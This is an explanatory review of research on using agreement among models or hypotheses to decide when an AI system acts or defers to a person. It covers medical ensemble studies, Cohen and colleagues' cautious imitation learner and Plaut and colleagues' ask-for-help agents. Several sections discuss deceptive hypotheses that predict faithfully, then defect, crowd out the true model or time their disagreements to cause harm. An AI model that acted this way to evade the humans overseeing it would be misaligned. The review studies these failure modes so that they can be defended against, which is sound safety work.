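Zuin and Veloso (2025), in *A 6 or a 9?*, tested agreement on hospital records. They trained models on 453 COVID-19 patients at one Brazilian hospital to predict deaths 20 days ahead, and tested them on 4,018 patients at another. They sampled 100,000 models that used different sets of features, kept the 2,554 that performed well enough, and from these built an ensemble whose members relied on different information, to avoid near-copies. The members performed similarly at the first hospital but less predictably at the second. Accuracy at the second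 hospital was close to 100% when the members agreed and close to chance when their votes were evenly split. The same pattern appeared when they trained models to diagnose Alzheimer's disease in a geriatrics department and tested them in a neurology department.

Zuin and Veloso interpret agreement as a sign that a patient resembles those in the training data. Their results also fit the possibility that some patients are unusual but every set of features still predicts the same outcome. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to measure how unusual each patient is and analyze the unusual ones separately.

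In another of their experiments, models that learned to recognize COVID-19 from blood counts, without any examples of other viruses, misdiagnosed some influenza patients from 2019 with COVID-19. Adding patients with other viruses to the training data reduced these errors. If every model in an ensemble had the same gap in its training data and learned signs of viral infection in general, the models could agree on the wrong diagnosis.

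### Testing agreement on a held-out style

The table shows which studies used inputs unlike the training data and what each of them measured.

| Study | Test inputs | Unlike the training data? | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and Bouganis | Images of classes not on the list | Yes | Whether disagreement reveals unfamiliar images |
| Abe and colleagues (2022) | New and corrupted images of known classes | Yes | Whether disagreement increases on changed images |
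| Kim and colleagues | Leaderboard questions | Not tested | How often models share a wrong answer |
| Ding | Hard science and mathematics questions | Not tested | Whether repeated answers are right |
| Manrique and colleagues | Questions on Colombian law | Not tested | Shared wrong answers and the accuracy of a vote |
| Gupta and Singla | Colonoscopy images from other datasets | Yes | Whether low agreement reveals bad outlines |
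| Zuin and Veloso | Patients at another hospital or department | Yes | Accuracy at each level of agreement |

An engineer can measure the reliability of agreed answers directly by holding out a whole style or site, as the two medical studies did:

1. Remove every example of the style, such as sketches, from the training data. This includes any data used to pretrain parts of the models, because a network that has already learned from millions of sketches doesn't find them unfamiliar.
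2. Train the ensemble on the remaining data, and decide what counts as agreement before looking at the held-out inputs.
3. Run the models on the held-out inputs, and separate those with an agreed answer from the rest.
4. Ask people to label a random sample of each group without seeing the models' answers, and compare the error rates. Do the same for ordinary test inputs.

Suppose an ensemble trained on photographs and paintings gives these results when tested on 1,000 ordinary photographs and 1,000 sketches. For images the models disagree on, the error rate is that of the models' most common prediction.

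| Images | Agreed | Error rate when agreed | Disputed | Error rate when disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 900 | 1% | 100 | 40% |
| Sketches | 600 | 2% | 400 | 50% |

Here an agreed answer is almost as reliable for a sketch as for a photograph. A novelty detector that blocked every sketch would send 588 correct agreed answers to a person to catch 12 wrong ones. If a deferral is a tenth as bad as a mistake, deferring on all 600 agreed sketches is as bad as making 60 mistakes, while answering them produces only 12. If the error rate for agreed sketches were 20%, answering would produce 120 mistakes, so deferring would be better. An error rate that high would also suggest that the models shared a blind spot.

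The engineer should also check whether the ensemble is worth the extra computation. Given Abe and colleagues' findings, a natural comparison is to let one model answer only the 600 sketches it is most confident about. If it makes no more than 12 mistakes, agreement has added nothing in this test.

The true error rate can be above zero even if the engineer finds no errors. If the rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in 300 randomly chosen agreed answers is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the engineer can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%. One error would raise this bound to about 1.6%. After n checks without an error, the bound is roughly 3/n.

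The number of checks needed depends on how bad a mistake is compared with a deferral. If a mistake is ten times as bad, 29 checks without an error are enough to justify answering. If it is 1,000 times as bad, about 3,000 are needed. The checks also have to be independent, because 300 images of ten patients may contain little more information than one image of each.

The bound applies only to inputs like those checked. Three hundred correct answers on pencil sketches are weak evidence that the models will be correct on cartoons, X-rays or images designed to fool them. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar limit on predicting a model's errors from its consistency under small changes to an image, such as blurring. On noisy images, consistency added information beyond the model's confidence only when the data used to fit the predictor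 included labelled examples of noise. The gain was about half as large when those examples contained only kinds of noise that differed from the noise in the test images.

To learn about new styles in general, the engineer has to hold out many styles, one at a time, and count styles instead of images. If agreement proves reliable in all of ten randomly chosen styles, the 95% upper bound on the share of styles where it fails is 26%. The bound is 53% for four styles and 95% for one. An engineer who can afford to label 3,000 images would therefore learn more about the next unfamiliar style from 100 images in each of 30 styles than from 3,000 images in one.

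## Acting in new situations when the hypotheses agree on what to do

An agent that acts for a person needs its hypotheses to agree only on which action to take, even if they differ about what the person wants or about the facts.

Suppose a household robot has seen its owner turn off the gas stove every time she goes out. She may want to prevent fires or to save energy. One day she goes out and leaves an electric heater on, which the robot has never seen before. The robot should switch it off under both hypotheses, so it can act without knowing which one is true. It also doesn't need to know how long she will be out, because the heater should be off regardless. If she leaves a candle burning, the robot should put it out under the fire hypothesis but has no reason to under the energy hypothesis, so it should ask her.

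This agreement applies to only one action at a time. Switching off the heater rules out neither hypothesis, and they may disagree about what the robot should do in the next situation.

### Acting with the lowest probability

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) presents an agent that imitates a person, called the demonstrator. A KWIK learner deletes a hypothesis after one wrong prediction, but this agent can't, because people don't always do the same thing in the same situation. The agent's actions also affect what it meets next, so one mistake can lead it into situations that the demonstrator would never have been in. Earlier theory avoided this problem by assuming that the environment restarts, which for a driving system would mean getting a new car after every crash.

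Here a hypothesis is a model of the demonstrator, which gives each action a probability in every possible situation. Each model starts with a prior weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps a model if

its weight ≥ β · (its own weight + the weights of all models ranked above it),

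where β is a small number that the designer chooses. With weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01 and a β of 0.05, the agent keeps the first three models and ignores the fourth, because 0.01 is less than 0.05 · 1. A smaller β keeps more models.

The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept model gives it. These lowest probabilities can add up to less than 1, and with the probability left over, the agent asks the demonstrator to choose. Suppose it has kept three models and there are two possible actions:

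| | Action A | Action B | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Model 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Model 3 | 0.85 | 0.15 | |
| Agent | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If each model gives a single action a probability of 1, this rule is the same as deferring when the models disagree. If they all give A a probability of 1, the agent takes A. If one gives A a probability of 1 and another gives it 0, every action's lowest probability is 0, so the agent always asks. But the models can also agree that the demonstrator is equally likely to do A or B. The lowest probabilities are then 50% each and add up to 100%, so the agent picks between A and B at random without asking.

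As long as the true model is among those kept, the agent never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. When the agent asks, the demonstrator may choose the same action, so the action's total probability can rise to at most 1 + q times the demonstrator's, where q is the probability of asking. In the table q is 0.1, so no action becomes more than 10% more likely. These increases can compound over many steps. If q were 0.1 on each of 100 steps, this limit would allow some sequences of actions to become 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, times as likely. A useful guarantee for a whole run therefore depends on the agent asking less and less often, until questions are rare.

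### A travel agency with three fussy clients

The input to each model is the agent's whole history of actions and observations. This history gets longer with every step, so no input occurs twice, and a system that deferred on every input it hadn't seen before would always defer. A novelty detector could avoid this only by measuring how closely old histories resemble the new one. Cohen and colleagues' agent doesn't need a separate measure, because each model already determines which parts of the history matter.

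In their simulation, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation involves four yes-or-no choices about whether the restaurant should have many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialties and photogenic food. For each client and each choice, the demonstrator picks "yes" with a probability of one third, two thirds or 1. That makes 3¹², or 531,441, possible models, all of which depend only on which client is asking. A client quits if the recommendations become more than 100 times as likely under some other set of tastes as under the client's real ones. A client who always wants a Michelin star therefore quits after one recommendation of a restaurant without a star.

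Cohen and colleagues ran the agent 20 times for 32,768 steps each. No client ever quit, and the agent asked the demonstrator about 487 times per run. Clients wanted a recommendation on about three-eighths of the steps, so the demonstrator still had to handle about 4% of the requests.

In one step from these runs, the agent's models agreed on an action while disagreeing about what the client wanted. After 1,000 steps, the agent was still keeping many models of the second client. Some assigned a one-third chance that the client wanted vegetarian options, and others assigned two-thirds. The kept models assigned probabilities from 11% to 44% to recommending a starred, photogenic restaurant with few vegetarian options and no unfamiliar specialties, and the most probable model assigned 22%. The agent could therefore send this recommendation on its own with a probability of 11%, without finding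 out which model was right.

### The safety theorem and its size

Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event would be unlikely enough with the demonstrator acting the whole time, it is also unlikely with the agent acting. The theorem requires realizability, which here means that the true model of the demonstrator has a prior weight above zero. It also requires the environment to respond to an action in the same way whether the demonstrator or the agent chose it. This requirement would fail if, for example, a client quit on learning that software had picked the restaurant.

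The proof first shows that the agent probably never drops the true model. The chance that it ever does is at most β/w. In the simulation β was 10⁻¹⁴, so if all the models started with equal weight, this chance was below one in 100 million.

The second step limits the questions. If q is the probability of asking at each step, the expected sum of q³ over all steps is at most

|A| · β⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

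where |A| is the number of possible actions. A finite sum doesn't mean that the questions ever stop. If q were 1/√t at step t, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the agent would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and would go on asking forever. They would just become rarer.

These bounds are far too loose to explain the simulation. With 17 actions (16 recommendations and doing nothing), the limit on the sum is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, while the agent asked 487 questions in the run. The safety bound depends on this limit and decreases only with the cube of the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the event's probability under the demonstrator. For a run as long as the simulation, the bound is informative only if p has more than 10¹⁹ zeros after the decimal point. In practice, the guarantee therefore covers only things the demonstrator would never do. The true model gives such an action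 a probability of zero, so as long as the agent keeps that model, it never takes the action on its own.

Cohen and colleagues list the need for a good β among the main weaknesses of their results. The designer has to set β well below w, which is usually unknown, and they have no general advice on estimating it. They also expect that in many settings no model will match a real person exactly. They suggest, without proof, that if the best approximation rarely causes certain bad events, the agent may rarely cause them too.

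### How many questions bad models can force

Cohen's Alignment Forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021) presented the work as a way to handle models with goals of their own. Such a model might predict the demonstrator perfectly for years, then make one wrong prediction when a wrong action would serve its goal. Under the lowest-probability rule, it can't cause that action by itself. If the true model gives the action a probability of zero, the agent asks the demonstrator instead.

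One commenter on the post worried that the agent would have to ask too many questions. Suppose there are four hypotheses, one true and three bad, and four decisions. On three of the decisions, the true hypothesis and two bad ones recommend a safe action, while the third bad one objects. On the fourth, all three bad hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action and only the true one objects. The agent sees the same three-to-one split on every decision, so it has to ask every time. With N hypotheses of equal weight, it needs about N questions, or 1/w, where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The commenter thought that the prior weight of a correct model of a person was probably below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴, which would make the number of questions absurdly large.

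Cohen agreed that the number of questions could be no better than 1/w in this case, and said that the bound he had proved was worse. But he thought the case was unrealistic. If the agent's first observation is a paragraph of text, at least half of the models that start with more weight than the true one will have predicted something else. As long as each answer removes half of the remaining models of this kind, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. (For the commenter's figure that would still be 10¹⁴ questions, although a paragraph could remove far more than half.) Once the only models left with significant weight are the true model and those that predict well on purpose, the important quantity is the weight of the latter relative to the true model's.

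Cohen and the commenter disagreed about that ratio. The commenter thought that if models were a trillion bits long, the right one could easily be 100 bits longer than a deceptive one. Under a prior that halves a model's weight for every extra bit, the deceptive one would then have 2¹⁰⁰ times as much weight. Cohen guessed that the right model would be shorter, because a deceptive model has to work out what the demonstrator would do and then also decide when to depart from it. The commenter replied that a short program can generate and run a longer one, so a deceptive model might be shorter than the model of a human that it runs. Neither offered a proof, and the ratio remains the main uncertainty about how demanding this approach would be.

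Another commenter sketched a rule that needs fewer questions by giving up unanimity. It assumes that the bad hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε and that the true one has at least δ. With two possible actions and no randomness, the agent adds up the prior weight of the surviving hypotheses on each side. If one side leads by more than ε, or if the other side is empty, the agent acts. Otherwise it asks. A lead of more than ε means that the bad hypotheses can't have decided the result. Each question in a close contest removes about half of the surviving weight, until what is left is about ε. After that, each question removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of δ or more. The total is roughly

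log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

If ε is 1/1,000 and δ is 1/100,000, this is about 110 questions, while the unanimity rule could need up to 100,000. The first commenter accepted that the argument works for demonstrators who never act at random, but thought that ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Unlike the unanimity rule, this rule also acts on inputs the hypotheses disagree on, so it is safe only if the estimate of ε is right and the majority of the remaining hypotheses can be trusted.

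### Whether the true model can be pushed out

Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the term "inner alignment", raised a different possibility. Many deceptive models might start with more weight than the true one and all match the demonstrator perfectly until the agent no longer uses the true model. They could then all output the same harmful action at once, and the agent would take it without asking.

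Cohen answered that this can't happen if β is low enough. A model that makes the same predictions as the true one can't gain weight relative to it, because each observed action multiplies both weights by the same factor. Another model can gain relative weight only when it happens to give a higher probability to what the demonstrator did. When the demonstrator follows the true model, the expected value of the reciprocal of that model's weight never rises. The reciprocal starts at 1/w, and the agent can drop the model only if the reciprocal climbs above 1/β. The chance that this ever happens is at most β/w, which is 0.1% if w is one in a million and β is one in a billion.

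If β is too high, the agent may ignore the true model from the start. If β is very low, the agent has to check a huge number of models, up to 1/β, and disagreement from any one of them can lead it to ask a question. Lowering β makes a catastrophe less likely but can require many more questions and much more computation.

In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski (2021) collects objections to the "consensus algorithm", the general method of acting only when a set of hypotheses agree. One objection is that the method requires that no rival ever get lucky enough to displace the true hypothesis from the set. Cohen's theorem allows for lucky rivals, but may require an extremely small β. Demski very conservatively estimates that a brain could be arranged in 10¹⁰⁰ ways, assuming 100 neurons with ten states each. If all these candidates had equal weight, β would have to be below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and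 the agent might have to run all of them.

The objection Demski considers the real deal-breaker is that bad hypotheses can still determine when the agent asks. A self-driving car might stop to ask for help in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre. More generally, asking affects the world, and a bad hypothesis could disagree with the others exactly when the question, or a tired person's poor answer, would do the most damage. The safety theorem doesn't remove this problem, because it assumes that the demonstrator can always take over and that being asked has no effect. Demski adds that the agent can't finish asking its questions in a safe place before it starts work. If the hypotheses are computer programs, there is no computable limit on how long the last disagreement could take to appear.

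In a comment on Demski's post, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy defended a version of the method. She thought it could control bad hypotheses if the prior was good enough, and she accepted a tradeoff between safety and capability. The resulting system would help design a better one rather than drive cars. This answers the car example, since a research assistant can usually wait for a reply, but it doesn't rule out harm from the questions themselves.

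The dispute is less advanced for neural networks. A commenter on Cohen's post pointed out that separately trained networks may share errors, and the experiments in the previous section later confirmed this for some systems. Cohen agreed and said he claimed a solution only for ideal Bayesian reasoning.

### Asking when a situation is far from the familiar ones

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) avoid Bayesian weights because the weights are often too hard to compute. Their agent asks a human mentor when an input is too far from those it has already asked about. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error.

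Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities. A 99.9% chance at each step therefore gives only about a 37% chance over 1,000 steps. The agent never observes these probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers.

Plaut and colleagues need an assumption that connects one input to another, which they call local generalization. Write m(x) for the mentor's action on input x, and μ(x, a) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the agent takes action a there. For some constant L and any two inputs x and x′,

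|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Under this assumption, using the mentor's action from a similar case can't be much more dangerous than using the right one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, a later paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), gives the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably carry similar risks of cancer, so how a doctor handles one is a good guide to handling the other. If L were 0.1 per millimetre, copying the action would add at most one percentage point of risk. If the danger jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption could fail when distance was based only on size in millimetres, and the agent would need a distance measure that put the two spots far apart.

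The agent first picks an action using a standard learning method that gives more weight to policies that have matched the mentor's answers. It then finds the nearest stored case in which the mentor took that action, and asks the mentor if that case is too far away. The learning method limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits how bad each one can be. Unlike an ordinary novelty detector, the agent can ask about an input that is close to many old cases if the mentor took a different action from the agent's choice in all of them.

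Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help both go to zero as the planned number of steps grows. The mentor's policy has to belong to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. For example, a class with finite VC dimension is enough if no small group of inputs is too common.

The later paper extends the result to agents that also have to do something useful. It starts from a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Trying an action could leave the agent with low reward forever, but it can find out which one is safe by asking the mentor once. Earlier guarantees for agents with mentors covered only finite sets of states, where an agent could eventually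 ask about every state. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many, since they expect a real agent will never see exactly the same state twice.

The number of questions depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. In the later paper's result on avoiding catastrophe, the number of questions grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps. Ignoring constants and other factors, a million steps would need about 32,000 questions in one dimension and about 530,000 in ten. A distance rule has to cover the whole space with examples, including the parts where every hypothesis agrees.

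The household robot would therefore ask about the heater, unless its distance measure placed heaters near stoves. An agent that relied on agreement would switch the heater off. With the X-rays, the agreement rule could be more cautious. If the danger jumps at 3 mm under one hypothesis but not under another, the two can disagree about the 3.1 mm spot. The agent would then ask, even though the spot is very close to a familiar one.

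### Agreement when errors are irreversible

Plaut and colleagues prove that without local generalization, an agent that asks its mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps can't be sure of avoiding catastrophe, and in the worst case is almost certain to cause it. This holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the mentor's policy is to take one action inside an interval and another outside it.

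Suppose the agent will see a million numbers and can ask 100 questions. The number line is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and the mentor takes action 1 in one secret section and action 0 everywhere else. Any action that differs from the mentor's is fatal. The agent has at most a 1% chance of asking about the secret section, but about 100 of the million numbers will fall there. If it always takes action 0 when it hasn't asked, it fails on the first number in the secret section. If it tries action 1 in a section it hasn't asked about, that section is almost certainly the wrong one. Either way, the chance of catastrophe is about 99%.

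Acting only when the hypotheses agree can prevent this catastrophe, but it takes more than 100 questions. As with the intervals earlier, every new number is disputed until one lands in the secret section, which takes about 10,000 steps on average, and an agent that defers on disputed inputs will ask at every step until then. After that it rarely needs to ask, and it never makes a mistake. But a narrower section would take longer to find, so any question budget that shrinks to a negligible share of the steps will be too small for some sections.

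Cohen and colleagues' agent can fail here if β is too high. If it has 10,000 equally weighted models, one for each section, a β of 1/1,000 lets it consult only 1,000 of them at a time. Those models will all agree on action 0 in most sections, and the agent will probably act in the secret section before it has ever consulted the true model. Their agreement is worthless because it leaves out the other models. With a β below 1/10,000, the agent would consult every model and ask for help in time.

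Local generalization rules out this example, because under it an action can't be perfectly safe on one side of a line and fatal just across it. But this assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues show that if the mentor's policy can be any function, an agent that rarely asks will make so many small mistakes that a catastrophe is almost certain. Suppose there are again 10,000 sections and a million steps, but the right action varies independently from section to section and L is 1. A wrong action adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but an agent that guesses wrong half the time would have less than a 1 in 200,000 chance of finishing the run without a catastrophe.

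When errors are irreversible, agreement among the hypotheses can justify an individual action, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent will soon be able to work alone. The agent may need to keep asking a person questions for a very long time, and a designer who limits the questions to save effort removes the protection against these errors. The agent also needs something safe to do if the person can't answer in time, and some tasks may not have a safe option.

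An agent that acts without asking whenever its models are certain and agree can't discover an error that all the models share. Plaut and colleagues' first algorithm also asks questions at random steps, which can reveal such errors. In one dimension, over a million steps, it would ask at random about 10% of the time, so if the first wrong action is fatal, there is only about a 10% chance that a random question comes in time to prevent it. Asking about situations that haven't happened yet could help more. Cohen and colleagues describe experiments by Brown and colleagues in which an imitator could ask at any time what the demonstrator would do in any of a fixed set of states, and chose the states where it estimated the most was at risk. An agent could use such questions to check a dangerous action on which its models agree before it has to take it.
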